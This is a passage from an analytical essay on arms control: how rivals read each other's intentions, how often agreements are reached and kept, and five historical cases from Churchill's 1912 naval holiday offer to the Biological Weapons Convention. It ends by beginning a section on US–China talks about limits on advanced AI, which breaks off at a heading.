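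American silence was just as misleading. Savranskaya and Blanton report new evidence that Reagan and Shultz took the 1986 abolition plan seriously but met strong resistance from their own government and NATO allies. Soviet leaders received no positive response and could easily have concluded that Reagan was not interested.

### Which signals people notice

Kydd's model assumes that everyone who sees a costly signal learns the same thing from it. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used archives to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She found that leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to the rival's military capabilities,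 which they were trained and organised to count.

This helps to explain why the same concessions affected people so differently. Reagan and Shultz met Gorbachev repeatedly and revised their views, while the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, remained deeply suspicious. Margaret Thatcher said she could do business with Gorbachev in December 1984, three months before he took power and before he had conceded anything.

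In Bayesian terms, these people disagreed about how likely an exploiter was to do what Gorbachev did. Anyone who thinks a deceiver would behave exactly like a sincere reformer will multiply the odds by 1 each time and never change his mind. A government that wants its offer to change a rival's view of its intentions should therefore let leaders meet and also give the rival's analysts something they can count. But relying on personal impressions alone is dangerous. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 mistakenly believing that Hitler would keep his word.

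### Whether intentions can be known at all

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can't be confident that their rivals are benign. He reasons that intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who have reasons to hide them, and that outsiders can explain almost any action in more than one way. According to Yoder and Haynes, he objects to costly signals because a frightened state would find it too dangerous to make a concession big enough to be convincing, and an exploiter could copy any concession that was safe to make.

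The narrow ranges of α at low trust show that this is a serious problem. But a state doesn't need to be confident in the everyday sense to hold back. With the payoffs used here, it needs a probability of two thirds, and it needs only 27 percent to open talks in the worked example. Yoder and Haynes point out that a rational state can't assume the worst and ignore informative signals. They think Rosato's side may still be right about the way many people behave, since a good number of their students did assume the worst.

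Rosato also argues that intentions can change, so even a correct reading can go out of date. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow briefly removed Gorbachev in a coup. Had they succeeded, what Washington had learned about him would have been of little use. Suppose two returned offers have raised trust to 0.76, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that a new government takes over in the rival state. If any new government is as likely to be an exploiter as not, then without new evidence trust falls below two thirds after five years.

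Fresh evidence can make up for this. If an agreement lets a state watch its rival comply, trust stays at 0.76 as long as a conditional cooperator is about 15 percent more likely than an exploiter to comply in a given year. But an exploiter that was waiting for its new missiles would comply just as reliably, so another year of compliance would be no reason to trust the rival more.

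## How often arms control agreements are reached and kept

The 6 percent chance of success in the worked example is invented. A better figure is hard to estimate from history because researchers have a fairly good list of the arms control agreements states have signed over the past three centuries, but no comparable list of the attempts that failed to produce one.

### Three centuries of agreements

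Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states over the same period.

An agreement counts if it is in writing and restricts the military capabilities or activities of states that are, or might become, adversaries. It can be a full treaty or a less formal political or military arrangement, with two parties or with most of the world's governments. Demilitarised zones and the terms that end wars count. The list also includes some agreements that one side imposed on the other, such as the Treaty of Versailles, which limited the German army. It omits tacit restraint, including some that worked, although Schelling and Halperin regarded tacit restraint as arms control.

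Some agreements provide for on-site inspections, while others rely on the parties to report on themselves. Vaynman writes that states most often avoid both kinds of agreement and continue competing. Coe and Vaynman attribute this mainly to the dangers of being inspected.

### Political upheaval as an opening

Vaynman argues that states are more likely to sign arms control agreements when political upheaval, such as a change of leader or mass unrest, makes them less sure what a rival will do. This is surprising because political scientists usually treat uncertainty as a cause of conflict.

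The effect depends on what a government believed before the upheaval. Suppose it thought there was a 90 percent chance that the other state was a conditional cooperator. With the stag-hunt payoffs used earlier, restraint is worthwhile when that chance is above two thirds, so the two could hold back informally. If a new leader lowers the estimate to 60 percent, informal restraint is no longer worthwhile. A written agreement with light reporting might be enough to restore it. Vaynman calls this hedging.

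Vaynman calls the opposite case risking. In the worked example, if the government thought there was only a 10 percent chance that its rival was a conditional cooperator, an attempt would be worth −4.4, and its value would still be slightly negative if monitoring caught nine cheats in ten. If upheaval in the rival state raises the chance to 35 percent, the attempt is worth +2.1, even though the rival is still probably an exploiter. With the weaker monitoring considered earlier, the value drops to −0.24. This matches her claim that suspicious states will take the risk only if the agreement lets them watch each other closely.

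Vaynman (2014) had tested the idea in a dissertation with the same title, using agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. After controlling for other influences, she found that both leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely. Her main example of risking an agreement is the INF Treaty. Three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to accept limits.

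The finding that political upheaval makes arms control agreements more likely covers only whether states sign them. Upheaval can also undo agreements already signed, as the 1991 coup against Gorbachev might have done. Agreements may also still be rare after upheaval, since many governments fall without anyone proposing a treaty.

### The missing attempts

The success rate of arms control efforts is the number of agreements divided by the number of attempts, and nobody has made a full count of the attempts. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals sign 50 agreements over 50 years, or one agreement for every 100 years of rivalry. The same 50 agreements would mean a success rate of 50% if those pairs made 100 serious attempts, but only 5% if they made 1,000.

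Researchers have made partial counts of attempts at arms control. Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, assembled just over 40 negotiations from 1945 to 2010, including ones that failed. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, describes her dataset as covering every agreement proposed since 1945, with the date of signature if there was one. But such lists probably miss failures that left no public record, such as an idea that an envoy raised in private and that got no answer, and this makes the success rate look too high. If researchers mistake offers made only for show for serious ones, the rate looks too low.

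Even well-documented cases are hard to count. Nelson treats the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 as a failed negotiation, because Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on missile defence. But they signed the INF Treaty 14 months later, using terms they had largely settled at Reykjavik. The success rate is one half if these count as two attempts, and 100 percent if they count as one. Talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact raise the same problem. The first talks ended without an agreement, but the talks that followed produced the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The first talks may not have been a serious attempt, since neither superpower wanted them to succeed.

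A better count would start with rivalries instead of negotiations. *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (Bonin 2016) takes a similar approach, comparing pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949, including pairs with few or no agreements, such as the United States and China. Researchers could search each pair's archives for every serious offer, answered or not, and record what officials at the time thought of its chances. They would also have to decide in advance how long a pause must last before the next offer counts as a new attempt.

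Even a complete count would mislead a government that took the average success rate as its own odds, because states choose when to try. For example, states might have 100 occasions to seek an agreement, with a 50 percent chance of success on 20 of them and a 5 percent chance on the other 80. If they try on all 20 of the promising occasions and 10 of the poor ones, they can expect 10.5 successes in 30 attempts, a rate of 35 percent. If they tried every time, the expected rate would be 14 percent. Either average would overstate the odds for a government facing one of the poor occasions, which are still 5 percent.

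That distortion depends on governments mostly seeking agreements when relations are good. They may also try hardest when relations are bad and the danger is greatest, which would lower the recorded rate. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) finds agreements made under both conditions. The superpowers reached SALT I during a thaw and negotiated the INF Treaty amid high tension. So we can't assume that the historical rate is too optimistic, though it probably is for a government considering an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

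### What becomes of agreements after signature

There is more evidence on how agreements fare after states sign them. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* examines 22 agreements made since the First World War and scores each from 0 to 1. The score depends on how long the agreement lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they later went to war with each other and why. Thirteen agreements score 1, five count as partly successful, and four count as failures.

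A success rate of 59 percent sounds encouraging, but the agreements are very different from each other. Grouping them by whether they involved rival great powers, and whether they put numerical limits on a country's forces as a whole, gives this:

| Agreements | Successful | Partly | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits, great-power rivalry | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| No national limits, great-power rivalry | 6 | 0 | 1 |
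| No great-power rivalry | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The top row is closest to what people usually mean by an arms agreement between rivals, and it has the worst record. Its two successes, the peace terms of the 1940s and the 1990 treaty on German reunification, are both settlements linked to the Second World War. According to the study, the first succeeded for reasons that had little to do with arms control. Without those two settlements and the treaties that ended the First World War, five peacetime agreements remain. The INF Treaty scores 0.6, the Washington naval treaty and the CFE Treaty each score 0.4, and the London and Anglo-German naval treaties each score 0.

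The second row consists of demilitarised areas and ceasefires. Four of its successes cover the Turkish Straits and the northern island groups of Spitsbergen and Åland. A great power gives up much less by leaving an island unfortified than by capping its whole fleet, and it can easily see whether the other side has built a fort.

The study also examines which combinations of features are associated with success, and finds that failed agreements more often lacked an outside body to carry them out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine have identical values on all four features in the study, yet the first two score 1 for success and the third scores 0.

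Scores like these also depend on when they are assigned. In 2013 Nelson called the CFE Treaty an enduring success, though she noted that recent withdrawals raised questions about its future. The later study does not count it as a success. Most agreements between Washington and Moscow have also gone from success to failure. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after 30 years, and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. New START, signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments extended it in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in force.

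A treaty that holds for 15 or 30 years may have achieved most of what its negotiators could reasonably have hoped for, though someone who thinks agreements should last could call this a record of failure. Such a treaty still worked if the parties would have armed differently without it.

### Whether compliance means much

States mostly obey their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this may be because the treaties require so little of them. They were replying to legal scholars who had inferred from the same pattern that enforcement matters less than people think.

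"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" defines the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state usually stands to gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to stop it. If states know this and can't arrange the punishment, they will sign shallow agreements and keep them. If states keep nine treaties that change nothing and break a tenth, deep one, the compliance rate is 90 percent, although none of the ten has produced lasting restraint.

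A much larger body of evidence fits this argument. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. These small effects are compatible with high compliance, because shallow agreements would produce both.

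Trade, the exception, differs from arms control in how safely a government can respond to a violation. It can answer an illegal tariff with its own, quickly and without much danger, but answering a hidden missile may mean starting an arms race. Still, the review is a weak guide to any single arms treaty between two rivals. Researchers can compare countries that joined a human rights treaty with countries that stayed out, but they have no second pair of superpowers without SALT I to compare with the United States and the Soviet Union.

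Compliance can also understate an agreement's value, because an agreement that one side partly breaks can be more useful than one that everybody keeps but that achieves little. Egel and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union broke both SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the second by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed, and the two sides went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START I before they settled the matter in 1989. American officials doubted Russia's compliance with the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over other members' territory, from at least 2010, but the treaty still gave them information they badly needed about Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014.

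### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

All this evidence comes from history, where researchers can't vary one thing at a time. An experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), tested whether groups can avert a shared catastrophe. Players in groups of ten announced non-binding proposals and pledges, and then could pay into a common fund. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group suffered a large loss. Some groups knew the threshold, while others knew only the range it lay in.

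Groups mostly reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when it was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation much less.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten players each lose 15 unless they pay in 100 between them. If the other nine have paid 10 each, the last player will pay 10 to avoid losing 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. Within that range, each extra unit paid cuts the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. That is worth 3.75 to the group, but it costs the player who pays it 1 and benefits her by only 0.375. Each player would therefore rather cut her own payment, even though all ten would be better off paying 12 each to be safe.

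A known threshold for catastrophe makes the problem a stag hunt, but uncertainty about the threshold turns it back into a prisoner's dilemma. Arms control is usually closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows how many warheads, or how little warning time, would turn a crisis into war. Each side can therefore tell itself that one more weapon won't matter.

Two rivals have more reason to cooperate than ten players do, though. If two players each faced a loss of 75, the total at stake would be the same, but each extra unit would be worth 1.875 to the player who paid it, so both would have reason to keep paying. With a wider range of possible thresholds, from 50 to 150, the figure falls to 0.75 and neither has that reason. Research that narrows the uncertainty about what is dangerous might therefore help an agreement between two states, even if it reveals nothing about either side's intentions.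 The experiment can't show how much it would help, because its players had no history of hostility and could not gain by using the catastrophe against each other.

### What odds the record allows

The chance that an attempt produces a working agreement is the chance that the two sides sign, multiplied by the chance that what they sign works. The European study's best guide to the chance that a signed agreement works is its five peacetime agreements between rival great powers. None fully succeeded, but even if the true success rate were 45 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes in five independent cases. These five are not all independent, since the naval treaties built on each other. Counting partial successes gives three out of five. A reasonable guess for the chance that a signed agreement works is therefore 10 to 60 percent.

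The chance of signing is even less certain. If it is between 5 and 50 percent, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, the chance of a working agreement is between 0.5 and 30 percent. The break-even point in the worked example, 5.2 percent, is well inside that range. One official could put the chance at 3 percent and another at 15, and both could cite the historical record in support. In the worked example, the first would decide against seeking an agreement and the second would decide to seek one.

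The record is more useful for ruling out extreme claims than for giving a narrow range of odds. Hostile states have signed enough agreements, and kept enough of them for decades, that rivalry alone does not make the odds practically zero. The record also does not support expecting numerical limits between great powers to work more often than not. A government that wants a narrower range has to base it on the particular case. For example, if it thinks there is one chance in five of a signature, it needs a reason to believe that the resulting agreement would work more than 26 percent of the time.

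## What five past attempts gained and cost

Even with a reliable success rate, a government would not know how much harm a failed attempt does. Individual attempts can give some idea, provided we count only harm that would not have happened if nobody had tried. The outcomes of the five attempts here range from a flat refusal to a treaty that one party secretly broke on an enormous scale.

### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912–13

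In 1898 Germany began building a battle fleet with Britain in mind. *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (Bönker 2015) explains that the fleet's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones. He thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would therefore have to accept Germany as an equal world power.

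Winston Churchill became the minister in charge of the British navy in October 1911. His first speech on its budget, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (Churchill 1912), set out a plan to keep 60 percent more dreadnoughts, the newest type of capital ship, than Germany had. Britain would also start two more for every one that Germany added to its existing plans. Churchill expected Germany to begin three capital ships in 1913 and Britain to begin five in reply. He proposed that both countries instead take a "holiday" that year and begin none. Germany would save £6–7 million, and by giving up its three ships it would keep Britain from building five.

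Churchill's offer needed no treaty and very little trust. Britain normally waited for Germany to begin its ships before beginning its own, so it gave up nothing in advance and could start building too if Germany broke the holiday.

Churchill renewed the offer twice in 1913. According to the naval historian John H. Maurer (2014) (not the Maurer who wrote *The Purposes of Arms Control*), Britain would drop four ships if Germany dropped two, which would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. In ship numbers, this was a good bargain for Germany. If Britain had 32 ships and Germany had 20, building four more British ships and two more German ones would raise Britain's lead from 60 to 64 percent, whereas a building holiday would keep it at 60.

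Germany refused anyway. In 1912 it gave no official reply, though the Kaiser sent Churchill a courteous message that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In 1913 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that he had yet to receive a formal proposal, while his government privately asked the British to stop mentioning the subject. The Kaiser took any limit on his fleet as an insult. Tirpitz worried about German politicians who wanted to cut his budget, and a pause would also have put shipyard workers out of a job. According to Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, German diplomats wanted Britain to first promise unconditional neutrality, which even a Liberal cabinet could not do.

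Churchill wrote in May 1914 that he expected no agreement, but wanted to clear up misunderstandings in case circumstances ever made one possible. He also saw that if Germany turned down a fair offer, he could more easily ask for more ships from the many Liberals in his own party who hated paying for the naval race.

Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere. Bönker thinks that after early 1912 all talk of holidays was propaganda, because neither country would negotiate about the essentials of its programme. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, as the German ambassador in London reported at the time. But an offer can be sincere even if its author would benefit from a refusal, and a politician who gains either way has a good reason to make an offer that will probably fail.

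The replies showed that Germany had no single position. Bethmann Hollweg and the foreign ministry saw battleships as something to trade for better relations, but Tirpitz could veto any deal, and the Kaiser sided with him. In effect, a conditional cooperator was running German diplomacy and an exploiter was running the navy. The offers put some pressure on the navy. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that parliament was less opposed to a naval holiday than before. But the offers may also have helped him. That November the British naval attaché in Berlin warned that another one would help those who wanted a larger fleet.

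The attempt did Britain very little harm, apart from some offended dignity. Tirpitz claimed it was damaging a fragile improvement in relations, but Langhorne finds that the naval question stayed much as it was. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, and the numbers would probably have been similar if Churchill had said nothing. Bönker adds that the naval race did not cause the decision to go to war, so war might have come even if Germany had accepted.

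In May 1914 Churchill wanted to meet Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta to discuss a naval holiday, limits on the size of ships and a system of mutual inspections. This attempt might have taught him the most, but the foreign secretary and the prime minister would not let him go.

### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement, 1935

Twenty-one years later, Germany accepted a far lower limit than any Churchill had proposed. The Treaty of Versailles had left it with a handful of old battleships and no submarines. Hitler was already breaking the treaty's limits on his army when he offered, in May 1935, to keep his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) accepted this four weeks later as a permanent ratio. Germany could have 45 percent of Britain's submarine tonnage, or up to 100 percent if it decided it needed more and discussed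 the matter with Britain first. The notes the two governments exchanged provide for no inspections or penalties.

Baliga and Sjöström report that British ministers worried about how hard it was to assess Hitler's real strength, but thought trusting him was a risk worth taking. The Admiralty expected Germany to build anyway and preferred a known limit to none, especially because Britain might also have to fight Japan. But before the end of June, Hitler assured the head of his navy, Admiral Erich Raeder, that the fleet would eventually reach full strength and fight Britain, according to *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*, in the online archive German History in Documents and Images.

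There is a good case that the agreement did not change what Germany built. German shipyards were short of steel and skilled workers, and the army and air force had priority, so Germany could not have built much faster without the agreement. It had already begun two battleships and launched its first new submarine when the governments exchanged notes. When war began in September 1939, Germany had those two battleships, three smaller armoured ships and 57 submarines, while Britain had 15 capital ships.

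Joseph Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), gives the Admiralty more credit. He argues that it hoped a fixed ratio would encourage Germany to build a small, balanced fleet like Britain's, which the Royal Navy knew how to beat, instead of concentrating on submarines and raiders. Germany did start to build something like this, but Raeder wanted battleships for his own reasons, so it is hard to say how much the agreement influenced that choice.

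Coe and Vaynman argue that limits on capital ships were the most successful arms control of the period because governments could verify them by espionage. But a battleship's tonnage is harder to verify than the number of battleships. Germany declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the international limit at the time, and built it more than 6,000 tons heavier. The British did not find this out before the war.

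Britain held back no ships because of its 1935 naval agreement with Germany, so German cheating could not have put it at much of a disadvantage. Britain's loss was political. In April 1935 Britain, France and Italy had agreed at Stresa to oppose further German breaches of Versailles, and two months later Britain approved one without its partners' consent. Best (1981), in *The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and Aspect of Appeasement*, notes that critics have often blamed the agreement for damaging this common front, and that it embittered relations with France when the two countries badly needed unity. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia that October would have split the front anyway, but the agreement gave France a separate reason to distrust Britain.

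Britain also learned very little about Germany's intentions. Germany stayed under the 35 percent limit for years, but it would have done so whether it was sincere or just unable to build faster. Clearer evidence came only in December 1938, when Germany claimed its full share of submarines, and in April 1939, when it renounced the agreement four months before the war. Without an agreement, Germany would probably have built much the same ships, and Britain would have been on better terms with France.

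### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After Hiroshima, only the United States had the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed a way to stop other countries from building one. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made bomb material. If a state seized the plants on its territory, other states would know at once and could seize the plants on theirs.

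President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the authority but added punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the system was working. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

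Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Even a conditional cooperator might have refused. Suppose 80 percent of conditional cooperators and 90 percent of exploiters would have done so. If the Americans had thought there was a 50 percent chance that Stalin was a conditional cooperator, his refusal should have lowered their estimate only to 47 percent.

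Historians have argued for decades about whether the offer was sincere. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), think it was not, because Truman lost any wish to share control of the bomb once the public learned early in 1946 that the Soviet Union had atomic spies in Canada. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blames both sides, concluding that neither would take the risks the other required. Acheson and Lilienthal almost certainly meant what they proposed, and Baruch's additions dismayed them. Truman told Baruch in the summer of 1946 that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. That doesn't settle whether Truman was sincere, because a sincere but frightened president would have said the same.

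Some of the Americans badly misjudged how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build one, but it tested its first in August 1949.

The United States gave up nothing while it waited for an answer. It exploded two bombs at Bikini in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech, and its stockpile grew from about nine bombs that summer to about 50 two years later. The Soviet project didn't slow down either. Stalin had made it a top priority in August 1945, and its first reactor started up a few days before the UN vote. So the arms race would probably have begun at about the same time without the plan.

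The talks did produce one concession when the Soviet Union offered, in June 1947, periodic inspections of declared nuclear plants, which would have stayed under national control. The Americans thought this far too weak, and in Stalin's case they may have been right, since he could have built a plant without declaring it. But international inspectors have worked in roughly this way since around 1960, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. The attempt failed to control the bomb, but it gave later negotiators a clearer idea of what inspections a suspicious state might accept.

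### The test ban, 1958–63

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start one, so President Eisenhower was more annoyed than impressed. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds the offer puzzling because the United States had better weapons and a ban would have helped it stay ahead.

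The Pentagon thought a pause in nuclear testing would put the United States at a military disadvantage, while the president's science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead. Eisenhower agreed to a pause in August, partly because continued testing was hurting the country's reputation abroad. Both sides hurried to test while they could. Eisenhower had already told the laboratories to add tests to their summer series, and the Soviet Union carried out 17 in September and October and two more in the first days of November. After that neither tested for almost three years, apart from some American experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

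The Arms Control Association's tally of tests shows what happened on either side of the pause:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

From 1958 to 1962 the two countries carried out 355 tests, or 71 a year, compared with 48 in 1957. The pause seems to have changed when tests took place more than it prevented them, though the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have encouraged testing anyway.

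The negotiators in Geneva meanwhile tried to turn the pause into a permanent ban, but could not agree on verification. In January 1959 American scientists reported that they could reliably detect underground tests only above about 20 kilotons, not 5 as they had believed. The United States therefore wanted more inspections inside the Soviet Union, which wanted as few as possible. Within weeks, American officials were paying more attention to who would be blamed if the talks failed. At Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy, now president, came home looking for a way out that would make the Soviet Union seem responsible.

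Khrushchev resumed testing first. He told his weapons scientists in July that tests would restart, announced it publicly on 30 August, and exploded a bomb two days later. The Americans had worried for years about secret underground tests. Their intelligence agencies had judged in April that the Soviet Union probably wasn't cheating, and no evidence has since proved them wrong. But a state can prepare to test without breaking a promise not to test. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests that year, including the largest explosion ever. The first American series began two weeks after the Soviet one, and McDonnell cites historians who say it had little scientific value because the laboratories had prepared it in a hurry. The main military disadvantage for the United States was that it had let its readiness to test lapse while the Soviet Union had stayed ready.

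In May 1963, Kennedy told reporters that he was still not hopeful about a treaty. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, he announced new talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. This first step in graduated reciprocation required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a long atmospheric series only seven months before and had no urgent need for another. The Soviet press nevertheless printed the speech in full, and in July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests everywhere except underground. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

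The United States offered a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev called it deceptive. He then came close to war over Cuba and fell out openly with China, so his earlier refusal was a poor guide to what he would accept later. The long argument over inspections had some value, because both governments learned from it that they could verify a ban on atmospheric tests without inspections. Each could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Public alarm about fallout and the shock of Cuba might have led to a treaty even without the failed pause, but negotiating it would probably have taken longer than ten days.

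None of the three countries that negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty tested above ground again. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively, which suggests that the treaty made a difference. But about two thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after 1963, underground. The treaty reduced fallout but did almost nothing to limit the arms race.

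### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. His advisers thought them unreliable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also feared that if the United States perfected the weapons, poorer states would gain a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. On that view, being cheated would do the United States little harm, so it had no strong reason to insist on monitoring.

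The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of civilian work on medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax within months if war had come.

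Other governments took a long time to find out. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992, 20 years after the convention opened for signature.

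By then cheating could do more harm. Governments had stopped vaccinating against smallpox because doctors had eradicated the disease, and the Soviet Union had prepared smallpox as a weapon. A threat of nuclear retaliation is also less convincing if the victim of an epidemic can't tell who started it. The Americans may have been right in 1969 that cheating wouldn't hurt them much, but the convention was meant to last forever.

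It is much less clear that the convention caused any of this. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), trace the programme back to the 1920s. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons more than two years before the convention existed. Without the convention, the United States would probably still have had none and the Soviet Union a great many. The convention contributed to the harm by falsely reassuring Western governments, which may have led them to spend less on vaccines and on watching Soviet laboratories, though nobody knows how much less.

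The Soviet leaders may not have been exploiters, strictly speaking. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that American counter-intelligence had fed the Soviet Union false reports of a secret American germ programme. Alibek said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. If the leaders also believed this, they armed because they expected their rival to arm, as a conditional cooperator would. Sending Soviet inspectors to American laboratories might have changed the leaders' minds.

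The Biological Weapons Convention also did some good. Almost every country has now joined it, and it gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for pressing Mikhail Gorbachev and then Boris Yeltsin to close down the Soviet weapons programme. They only partly succeeded, because Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories.

### Which endings did the most harm

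| Attempt | Monitoring | What the initiator gave up | Worst result | Without the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval holiday | Good, since warships are hard to hide | Nothing | The naval race went on | Probably the same |
| Naval agreement | No inspections | Its common position with France and Italy | A rift with France, and oversized German battleships | Similar ships, less of a rift |
| Baruch Plan | Very intrusive, but never tried | Nothing | A Soviet bomb in 1949 | Probably the same |
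| Test-ban talks | Weak underground, good in the air | For each side, almost three years of tests | A sudden Soviet series in 1961 | Tests spread more evenly, perhaps no treaty in 1963 |
| Biological weapons ban | None | Very little that the United States still wanted | A huge secret weapons programme | Much the same programme, perhaps better defences |

The worst violations followed the two signed deals with the poorest monitoring, as those who put verification ahead of trust would expect. Churchill and Baruch lost almost nothing when their offers were refused, because they had promised restraint only in return for restraint. The worked example's low cost of trying, 1 against an agreement worth 100, looks reasonable for an offer of that kind. The test moratorium had a higher cost because both sides stopped testing before they had agreed on anything permanent, and only one of them prepared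 to resume.

But the worst violations did not clearly cause the worst losses. Germany and the Soviet Union would probably have built most of what they built in violation of their promises even if they had made none. The clearest loss from any of these attempts was the damage to Britain's relations with France. Inspectors could not have prevented it, because it came from Britain making a separate deal with Hitler. A government that fears a failed attempt should therefore ask what it would do differently after signing. If it would forgo weapons it wants, or neglect its defences or its allies, a country that exploits the agreement can hurt it badly.

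Some of these losses look smaller than they were because of good luck. The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in a war, but nobody in 1972 could have known that it wouldn't. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement has to count the harm that cheating might do, even if no harm occurs in the end.

These five cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they cannot show how often attempts end in each way. A different five might have included a refusal that led to a war, or a well-monitored treaty that collapsed. The judgements about what would have happened otherwise are also open to dispute, especially for 1935. The cases do show that some failures do much more harm than others. A government that makes an offer conditional on the other side's restraint can lose very little if the attempt fails, while a government that gets a signature can still end up worse off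 than if its rival had refused.

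## Seeking limits on advanced AI between the United States and China

Churchill, Baruch and Nixon dealt with weapons that governments owned, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and sell it mainly for civilian use. The United States and China have begun to talk about its dangers, but neither has accepted a limit on the capabilities of AI systems or on the computing power used to train them. Some people think the two governments should seek such a limit even though they would probably fail, and others think the attempt would be a mistake.

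### What the two governments have agreed

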